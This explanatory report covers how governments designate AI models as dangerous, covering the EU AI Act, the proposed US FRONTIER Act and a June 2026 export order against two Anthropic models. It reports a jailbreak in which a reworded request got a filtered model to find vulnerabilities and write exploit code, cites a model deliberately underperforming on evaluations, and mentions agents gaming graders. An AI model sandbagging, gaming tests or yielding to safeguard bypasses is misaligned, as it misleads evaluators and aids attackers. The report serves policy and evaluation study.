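# How governments designate AI systems as dangerous, and what evidence they need

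## What it means for a government to designate an AI system as dangerous

A government designates an AI system as dangerous when a public body formally decides that a named system or model belongs to a legal class that carries legal consequences. The class might be "models with systemic risk" or models that present an imminent catastrophic risk. A minister's warning on television is not a designation because it has no legal effect.

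The main laws and bills of this kind aim at frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Legislators usually identify them by the amount of computing used in training, because a developer can count it before anyone tests the model. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the main American bill's is 10^26, ten times as much. An agency can use this measure to decide which models to examine, but it is only a stand-in for danger. Finding out what a model can help somebody do is a separate and expensive task.

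### Three forms of designation

The mildest form of designation gives a model a status that imposes duties on its developer but does not by itself take the model off the market. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the EU AI Act's rule that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission has indicated that a model's autonomy and use of tools can sway that decision. The developer of a model with this status must evaluate it, reduce its risks, test it by attacking it as a hostile user would, report serious incidents and guard against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

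An order that stops or limits a model is much blunter. The fullest American version is still a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Because the bill covers internal use, the Secretary could act against a model that no customer has ever used. The order could also be partial, barring only certain users or uses, or applying only while certain safeguards are missing.

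An export licence restricts who may receive a model, so the danger lies partly in the recipient. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of them, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and switched both models off for everyone. The licence requirement therefore worked as a suspension until Commerce ended it on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026).

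Designations also differ in how much of them the public can see. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish final orders, with redactions. But the government does not publish the kind of letter that Commerce apparently used against Anthropic, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). A company can therefore be under a restriction whose grounds its customers and rivals can't read.

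### Who takes part

A government agency decides whether to designate a model as dangerous, but the developer runs most of the tests and starts out knowing far more about the model than anyone else. In the EU, the Commission makes the decision, and its AI Office supervises general-purpose models. In the United States, the Commerce Department has filled this role so far. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body that began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

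An outside evaluator tests the model or checks the developer's work. Some evaluators are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and others are private. The FRONTIER Act would add a licensed kind, the independent verification organization (IVO). Every "very large" developer, one with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to retain an IVO (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

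Finally, a court decides whether the agency acted lawfully. It does this by reading the record, meaning the documents and data the agency relied on, rather than by running the model itself.

### Four questions that people confuse

A contested designation raises four legal questions: what danger the law requires someone to show (the danger threshold), how sure the decision-maker must be that the danger exists (the standard of proof), which side has to prove it (the burden of proof), and how closely a court checks the decision afterwards (the standard of review).

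Lawyers themselves mix these up. In *Nassiri vs. Chiropractic Physicians' Board of Nevada* (2014), two chiropractors complained to the Supreme Court of Nevada that a state board had disciplined them on mere "substantial evidence". The court answered that in the Nevada statute those words govern how a court reviews a board's findings, not how sure the board itself must be. The chiropractors had also confused the burden of proof with the standard of proof. The lower court had confused the standard of proof with the standard of review too, and the justices admitted that their own earlier opinions had contributed to the confusion. The wording alone doesn't show which kind of standard a rule sets, since a federal regulation on FindLaw's *Burden and degree of proof* page uses "substantial evidence" for a standard of proof, and a lower one than "more likely than not".

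A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A company sells a model called Alder. An outside evaluator switches off its filters and asks it 100 questions about troubleshooting failed laboratory steps in growing a dangerous virus. Alder answers 60 correctly, while working virologists average 40. With the filters back on, testers get useful answers to 3 of the 100 questions after two weeks of trying. Nobody has found any misuse.

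Under the EU's AI Act, Alder may meet the danger threshold without anybody looking at these answers, because the Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The FRONTIER Act requires much more. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If the harm would come from a biological weapon, the model's help must go beyond what is publicly available. For an emergency order, which suspends or restricts a model before full proceedings, the risk must be "present or impending". Sixty right answers don't establish any of this, and all of them might be in a textbook.

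Suppose the textbooks don't contain most of them, and the agency's scientists now put the odds that Alder meets the American threshold at 40%. The agency would lose if it had to show that this was "more likely than not", which lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence, but it could probably act if it needed only reasonable suspicion. The FRONTIER Act would require "adequate evidence", but its list of definitions doesn't include that phrase.

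Designating an AI system as dangerous involves two separate probabilities. The danger threshold concerns the risk of a catastrophe, so a system can meet it even if the catastrophe never happens. The standard of proof concerns how confident the agency must be that the risk exists. An agency could be 95% sure that Alder adds a one-in-a-hundred chance of a massacre, and that finding could satisfy even a strict standard of proof. The Nevada court thought that a standard below "more likely than not" would be nonsensical, since a tribunal could then reach a conclusion that it believed to be wrong. But a legislature that wants early action against AI models can let a smaller risk count as dangerous without lowering the standard of proof.

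If nobody ever checks the textbooks, Alder could stay designated in Europe while the order fails in America, because the two laws put the burden of proof on different parties. Under Article 52, the developer of a model that meets the capability condition has to demonstrate that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. If the developer can't, the model keeps its status. At a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would carry the burden.

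Because of the standard of review, the legal result may also differ from the truth about Alder. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could set aside a final order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. A judge who thinks Alder is harmless might have to uphold the order because the Secretary read the evidence reasonably. Even if Alder is as dangerous as the Secretary fears, the court could still set the order aside because the Secretary skipped the written finding that the bill requires.

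### From transcript to summary

The figure "60 out of 100" for Alder results from a series of choices that leave out some information, although it has been treated so far as a plain fact.

The first step is to choose an evaluation's tasks and settings: the questions, the tools, the computing allowed per attempt, and how hard testers work to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. The evaluation can't detect what its tasks leave out, and the settings can change the result considerably. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from tests of agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Supplying a missing tool frequently improved performance by more than 10%. On hacking tasks, agents kept improving as testers raised the amount of text the agents could process,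 across several orders of magnitude.

Each attempt leaves a transcript of the instructions, the model's reasoning, its actions, the replies from its tools and its final answer. The transcript is the most detailed evidence anyone will have, and it can show that a model planned to answer incorrectly, which a score sheet would not. In one transcript that Kirgis and colleagues cite, the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 was that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, so it should answer incorrectly on purpose.

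The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts, which found refusals and faults in tool use. That is too many to read closely by hand, so evaluators use language models to help. *Transect* (2026) cautions that this leaves analysts a lot of freedom in what they look for and how they label it. Even an agency that obtains every transcript therefore has to defend its interpretation of them.

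A grader then reduces each transcript to a pass or a fail, which doesn't show the reasons for the result. Some of these results are undeserved. CAISI searched its own logs and found agents that had passed by getting hold of the solution or gaming the grader. A model that refuses a question about viruses may also get the same zero as one that can't answer it. The choice of grader can decide the outcome. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), an AI judge passed 92.3% of the episodes that the benchmark's own scoring had failed.

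An average score can hide flaws in the test itself. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in a test of airline customer-service agents. When they dropped those tasks, the average score of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the agents had averaged under 2% on the flawed tasks. They started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they were more likely to find scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Airline customer service is also very different from virology. Still, the size of the error is a reason for caution about suspending or clearing a model based on a single percentage.

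The choice of statistic also matters. The airline score estimated how often an agent would succeed on all five of five attempts. An agent that succeeds on 80% of independent attempts would do so only about 33% of the time (0.8^5). For a weapon, the more important statistic may be how often the model succeeds at least once. A model with a 20% success rate will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). A model with a low average success rate can therefore still be a serious danger if the user can tell which attempt worked.

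Next the developer writes a report. Many such reports left out basic facts about method, so McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up a checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Under the checklist, a report should give the number of questions, the grading method, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, the performance of human experts, and any notable disagreement over what the results meant. If Alder's report left out the virologists' score of 40, readers could not tell whether 60 was alarming.

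The developer summary comes last and can be a single sentence. For its Llama 3.1 model, Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, object that a reader can't tell whether Meta tested the model with or without its safeguards.

### What a model can do and what its safeguards let users do

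Many designations will depend on the distinction behind that objection. Alder's 60 measures ability, which is what the model can do when nothing restricts it. Its 3 measures what got past the safeguards, which are meant to stop people from using a dangerous ability, for example by training the model to refuse or by filtering out certain requests.

Anthropic described its two models of June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. The two products would therefore get about the same result on a test of ability, but different results on a test of what an ordinary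 user can extract.

Bowen and colleagues assess whether a model is safe to release by considering both its abilities and how well it refuses harmful requests. A model with no dangerous abilities is probably safe to release even if its refusals are weak, though its developer should fix them before building a stronger model. A model with dangerous abilities and strong refusals may be safe to offer through a controlled online service. Publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is clearly unsafe because anyone who has them can train the refusals away. If a model has dangerous abilities and weak refusals, its developer needs stronger safeguards before releasing it in any form.

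Both numbers are less certain than they look. A test of ability can miss abilities that better elicitation would have found. A test of safeguards covers only the attacks that testers thought of, and somebody may find a new jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, a week later. Anthropic reported that an outside bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak, one that works on all kinds of blocked requests, in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but also that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in brief initial testing. The export order followed reports of a bypass within days.

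Legislators have to choose whether designation depends on a system's capability or on the risk from a particular activity. The EU's status depends mainly on capability, so Alder's filters would do little to prevent the designation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the test is whether a particular development, deployment or internal use presents the risk, so the filters could determine the outcome. The Secretary could allow the filtered version of Alder to stay on sale and forbid the unfiltered one.

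To designate a model as dangerous, an agency first needs a law that gives it the power, whether in export control, the AI Act or a new statute. It then has to determine what danger it must show under that law, obtain test data, and decide whether a developer's summary is enough or it needs the raw results. Next, it must judge what the results show about the model and whether it is sure enough to act. If the developer objects, the agency has to defend the decision before a hearing officer or a court.

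## Acting under existing US law: the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the United States had no statute specifically for taking a dangerous AI model off the market. The Commerce Department used export control law instead and kept Claude Fable 5 out of use for 18 days. The letter imposing the order contained no explanation, so most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from leaked correspondence, congressional testimony and Anthropic.

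### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9, Fable 5 with cybersecurity filters and Mythos 5 without them. The government already knew about Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that US officials, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break them before the launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak.

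Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round some of the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one.

Press reports collected by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3* differ on how this reached the White House. A White House official told WIRED that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary about Fable on Friday, June 12. Sources told the Financial Times that Jassy had raised broader worries about frontier models.

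At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times carried its story as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", with civil and criminal penalties for violations. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not identify foreign persons in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

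Lutnick seems to have wanted that result. The Wall Street Journal, as thezvi quotes it, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a call that evening, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the report is right, the licence requirement was meant as a recall from the start, and the worldwide shutdown was intended rather than a result of poor drafting.

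Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and the two sides then held daily talks. On June 26 Lutnick let Mythos 5 back first. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use it. The organisations on an attached list no longer needed a licence, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's own. Mythos had fewer safeguards than the filtered version, but Commerce knew who would be using it.

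Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable became available again the next day. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's withdrawal letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic, which were to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

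### The letter and its two legal grounds

Commerce normally controls exports through published lists and rules, which apply to everybody. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also privately notify a single company that certain exports now need a licence. This notice, called an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once, with no public consultation. Just Security notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

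A licence requirement isn't formally a ban, and Lutnick explained how to apply. Applying for a licence makes sense for a manufacturer with one large order for one Chinese factory. But Anthropic described Fable as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it could hardly have applied for a licence for each foreign user.

The first legal ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers emerging and foundational technologies. Under the U.S. Code, several departments first identify technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". They must consider whether other countries are developing the same technology, whether controls would hurt its development in the United States, and whether controls would work. The process must include a public comment period. The Secretary then controls "technology identified pursuant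 to" that process, and may do so through interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required".

The text is most naturally read to mean that the departments identify a technology first, and that an interim letter then only saves the time needed to write a full regulation. Commerce could answer that an interim power is of little use if it must consult the public before using it. The text only weakly supports that answer, because it applies the interim controls to technology that the departments have already identified. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it.

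According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that the order had gone through no interagency review. He said it hadn't needed one because "is informed" letters don't require the sign-off that the State, Defense and Energy departments give to licence applications. That may well be true of such letters in general, but section 4817 has its own interagency process for deciding which technologies count as essential, and the rules on licence applications don't remove it.

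The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules BIS administers under the Act. BIS introduced these military-intelligence controls in January 2021 in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). The provision lets BIS issue an individual notice when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve military intelligence, directly or by "diversion", in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

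This ground requires no public consultation, but it does require a finding about where a model might end up. An official could make that finding about a model with perfect filters if a hostile intelligence service could steal it. The official could also decline to make it about a model with weak filters if no such service wanted the model. The phrase "unacceptable risk" has no numerical threshold or standard of proof attached to it.

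Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding some factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on this ground unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly objects that the provision concerns a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. It adds that Lutnick did not explain what military-intelligence use he feared.

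The best defence of the order's breadth is probably the risk of diversion. A Russian agency could open an account in Canada, so a ban on Russian addresses might achieve little. But the same agency could use an American front company, which the order would not have covered if Anthropic had been able to tell its American customers from the rest. Section 4817 also requires the Secretary to consider restricted countries and likely users when choosing how strict a control should be, but Lutnick chose the same control for everyone. According to press reports that thezvi quotes, Britain asked for an exemption and the administration refused.

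### Whether using a model is an export

Both grounds also assume that Anthropic was exporting something. Lawyers found this harder to accept than the claim that Fable might be dangerous.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been controlling: the model's weights, its dangerous answers, and any access to it. The weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them can run the model. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign employees. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

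There is a respectable argument for controlling a model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If some hacking software is a controlled item, instructions for building it could count as technology, and Anthropic would be exporting them whenever Fable gave them to a foreigner. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that Lutnick's letter named the models and didn't mention particular answers or controlled items. Most of what people ask Fable has nothing to do with hacking. Rozenshtein thinks that to justify banning all use because some answers are dangerous, Commerce would need to show that the filters could not be trusted to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

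Access is legally the weakest of the three, but it is the one that mattered to customers. Companies have read BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 to mean that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if the software itself stays where it is. Mayer Brown points out that all three opinions were still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Its sponsors would have had little reason to propose it if BIS already had that power.

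The government's strongest reply would be to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, giving access to the model starts to resemble handing over the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An engineer can sometimes work back from object code to the human-readable source, with effort, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed export rule. Distillation also looks like a slow form of extraction that loses information, so it is hard to see why the law should treat it more strictly.

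The first ground may contain one more obstacle. American sanctions law protects "informational materials" from government control, a limit that the Harvard Law Review essay says the export regulations lack. But section 4817 also forbids the Secretary to use it against technology "described in section 1702(b)", which is the section that contains this protection. No court in this case decided whether a chatbot or its answers are informational materials.

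Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model.) On that reading, Anthropic could have kept Fable running on American servers and told Commerce that it was exporting nothing. Even thezvi, who considered the order absurd, thought it would be crazy for the company to try. The penalties were criminal, and the officials who had just sent the letter would have had to agree with this interpretation. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "at least" plausible on its face, which was enough for the models to be taken offline that evening.

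### What the government knew

Lutnick's letter contained no facts about the danger. Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only spoken evidence of one potential, narrow jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique and reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis for the order.

According to Anthropic, the report described routine defensive work. The company said its safeguards deliberately block many harmless requests to leave a margin for error, and that the Amazon technique had got some of these requests through without unlocking dangerous abilities. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. The models tested included Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and much older, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model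 Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic's account changed slightly. In its June 12 statement, the company mentioned only a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It first mentioned exploit code in its June 30 post. Anthropic wrote the first statement within hours and may not have fully understood the report. Still, the exploit was the most alarming item in the evidence, and anyone relying on the company's summary that night would not have known about it.

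The administration's account comes mainly from David Sacks, who had already left his post as White House AI adviser. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks described the export order as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Press reports summarised by Mayer Brown went further, describing access to unrestricted abilities such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working attacks on them.

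Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, has described the Amazon research in detail, in an account quoted by thezvi. She said she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read the paper. By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request to review the code for security problems but complied with a differently worded one. The researchers needed several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts. She thought none of this should have led to an export control. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

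If Moussouris is right, the research did not show Fable finding unknown flaws, and the public evidence favours Anthropic on this point. The evidence is weaker on what the same technique might have achieved against harder targets. All the models passed a task that even Haiku 4.5 can do, and such an easy task reveals little about how they would differ on difficult code. Defenders of the order compared this to a bear getting out of its cage, which is worrying even if the bear eats only two flowers.

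thezvi proposed a fairly simple experiment that could have settled much of this. It would use real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that weaker models could not. A tester who didn't know where the flaw was would use the technique on Fable, while others tried with the weaker models. If Fable did no better than they did, the technique had not unlocked Mythos's stronger abilities. Anthropic stated in its June 30 post that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it didn't describe a test of this kind.

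The claim that Anthropic refused to fix the problem is also hard to judge without knowing when officials first raised it. Even thezvi accepts that Anthropic declined to take Fable down when officials asked, and thinks it should have agreed, whatever it thought of their reasons. But he also writes that officials first objected on the Friday itself. If so, the refusal lasted only hours, and Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new filter in that time. The four House members asked Lutnick when officials first complained and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem.

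Kessler told the committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of what could happen if the model spread, not just on Jassy's intervention. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. When members asked whether BIS, which issued the order, had done this analysis, he said that the job belonged elsewhere in Commerce, and named CAISI. S&P Global's account of the hearing gives no date, method or result for a CAISI assessment before June 12. CAISI may still have done one, perhaps a classified one, and it could contain evidence far more alarming than Amazon's.

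Anthropic trained a new classifier to catch the Amazon technique. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Before the order ended, CAISI's researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and, in Anthropic's words, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

This endorsement is strange if it covers the old safeguards, since their weakness was supposedly the reason for the order. Spencer Fane repeats it as an independent finding, but it is Anthropic's own summary of a government test. The summary omits how many attacks CAISI tried, how long it spent testing and which attacks succeeded.

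### What was missing, and what speed may have gained

An agency that had to defend the June order in court would want a written finding of the danger, the tests supporting it, a reason to think Fable was more dangerous than its rivals, and a reply to the developer's objections. Lutnick's first letter contained none of these. The four House members asked for most of them on June 18, along with the names of the evaluators and the criteria for lifting the order. Fortune (2026) reported that officials had told Anthropic the restrictions would end once the government's security concerns had been dealt with. This is close to useless as a criterion, because Anthropic would know it had been met only when officials said so.

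The most serious gap was the comparison with other models. If GPT-5.5 could do everything in the Amazon report without a jailbreak, a rule that removed Fable should also have removed GPT-5.5, or officials needed to explain what made Fable different. An obvious possible difference is that Fable has Mythos's abilities behind its filters, so a hole in them might matter more than the same output from a weaker model. The government could reasonably have made that argument and tested it. Without it, people could suspect a grudge, particularly as the Pentagon had already tried to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order.

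Lutnick also didn't explain why a narrower order wouldn't be enough. The Amazon finding concerned Fable's filters, which Mythos never had, so it gave no new reason to take Mythos away from the organisations using it to find and repair their own weaknesses. Commerce could have restricted Fable alone, or demanded that Anthropic block all cybersecurity requests until it had a better filter. For the longer term, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could have published a temporary control listing the technical features that concerned it, so every developer could check its own models.

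There is a case for acting quickly, though. On the evening of June 12, officials had a report from a company with deep technical knowledge of Anthropic's products, and no quick way to find out how far the technique could be extended. If Sacks's description had been accurate, every extra hour would have given attackers time to use a very capable hacking tool, and a public consultation would have taken months. Mistakenly withdrawing a chatbot for a weekend does much less harm than an attack on a power grid.

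The order also led Anthropic, within 18 days, to add a new filter and promise the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, as the company had worked with government testers for nearly two years. But the shutdown also interrupted the work of defenders who used Mythos and, by thezvi's account, cut off the UK AI Security Institute, which had been one of the better sources of independent evidence about the safeguards. Nobody has published an estimate of what attackers would have done with Fable in those 18 days, so there is no good way to measure the shutdown's benefit.

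Urgency can excuse the lack of a hearing on June 12, but it is a much weaker excuse for the later letters. By June 26 officials had talked with the company daily for two weeks, and by June 30 CAISI had tested the new safeguards. The government could by then have written down what it had feared, what CAISI had found and why the danger had passed. According to Spencer Fane's description of the withdrawal letter, Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the order and promised no notice, hearing or appeal if Commerce did so.

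### The lawsuit and the promised standards

Mayer Brown mentions only one challenge to the order, brought by a customer. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to strike down the order (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the complaint argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, and it also raised the point about informational materials.

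Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether a model is a controlled technology, whether remote use is an export, or whether Commerce had enough evidence. An order that lasts 18 days can easily end before a court rules on it, and Commerce can then send another order based on the same untested legal theory.

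Kessler presented the episode to Congress as a step towards general standards. Asked whether the administration would issue public, industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier models, he replied, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). He gave the committee no criteria and said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". For now, he pointed to the president's executive order of June 2, which set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release and gave officials 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for deciding which models the scheme covers.

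The scheme looks less voluntary after June. Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they don't follow the scheme. OpenAI may already have reached the same conclusion. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners on the day Mythos came back.

Anthropic has started drafting its own standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would probably score low on taking the user beyond existing tools, given what Haiku 4.5 could do, and low or middling on effort because of the manual steps. It would score high on discovery, since the press had described it within days. Scoring its breadth would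 require testing it against many different and harder targets, and neither Anthropic's two statements nor Kessler's reported testimony includes results from such a test.

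## Acting under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lets the European Commission demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and sets out steps that can lead to such a demand. The Commission therefore does not have to rely on a broad reading of export law to act against a dangerous model. The Act separately covers the products that companies build on these models, such as a program that screens job applicants, and calls them "AI systems". If one is dangerous, a national authority usually deals with it under a different procedure.

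### Powers that began in August 2026

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could do little to a developer that ignored them. Its power to evaluate models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Act*. That extension would not apply to Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026.

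The EU amended the Act that same summer, on 27 July according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the rules for AI systems but did not change the Commission's powers over models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set procedures for testing models and fining developers. These took effect on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

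There is little public evidence of how this works in practice. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, July 2026) mentions no alert from the panel, whose job is to warn the Commission about dangerous models, but its members had been in post for only five weeks by then. The Commission must publish its list of models with systemic risk. However, its procedural rules don't require it to announce that it is evaluating a model, and the panel's rules don't list alerts among the documents for publication, so a lack of public reports is only weak evidence that there have been no alerts or evaluations.

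### How a model gets systemic-risk status, and how it loses it

A model gets systemic-risk status mainly by having "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the capability condition or of learning that it will. Since developers plan large training runs in advance, they can give notice before the model exists. According to the Act's recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs, early notice is especially important for models that a developer plans to release openly, because risks are harder to control after release.

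The developer can use the same notification to try to rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" based on the model's specific characteristics. A plausible candidate for rebuttal would be a model trained with a great deal of computing but by such a poor method that it is no better than models from years earlier. If the arguments don't meet that standard, the Commission must reject them, even if no official has tested the model.

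The Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert, that a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models above that threshold. To do so, it must assess the model using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces a recital that calls for an "overall assessment" of these criteria, and the Act sets no weights or passing score. Some of the criteria measure reach, so wide use counts towards designation even if a model's abilities are unremarkable. Article 52 doesn't state how sure the Commission must be.

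A developer can ask the European Commission to reconsider such a decision after six months, but the Commission's text requires "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". A company that thinks officials misread the original tests therefore can't use this procedure and would have to go to court. The Commission "may" reassess the model and has no deadline. If it confirms the designation, the developer must wait at least another six months before asking again. This is much slower than the 18 days Anthropic took to get the June order lifted, though a developer can keep selling its model throughout.

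Reassessment is available only for models that the Commission designated by decision. Article 52 gives no equivalent right to a developer that tried and failed to rebut the presumption based on computing power. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block a change within three months.

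### The scientific panel's alert

The European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026. Its members serve for two years and may not work for an AI developer. The panel's most important power is to send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. According to the Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue one if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic-risk status.

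"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, but the panel must suspect a "concrete identifiable risk", so a general worry that models are becoming too capable wouldn't be enough. The panel has to describe the facts and its reasons, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members, 31 of the 60, to agree.

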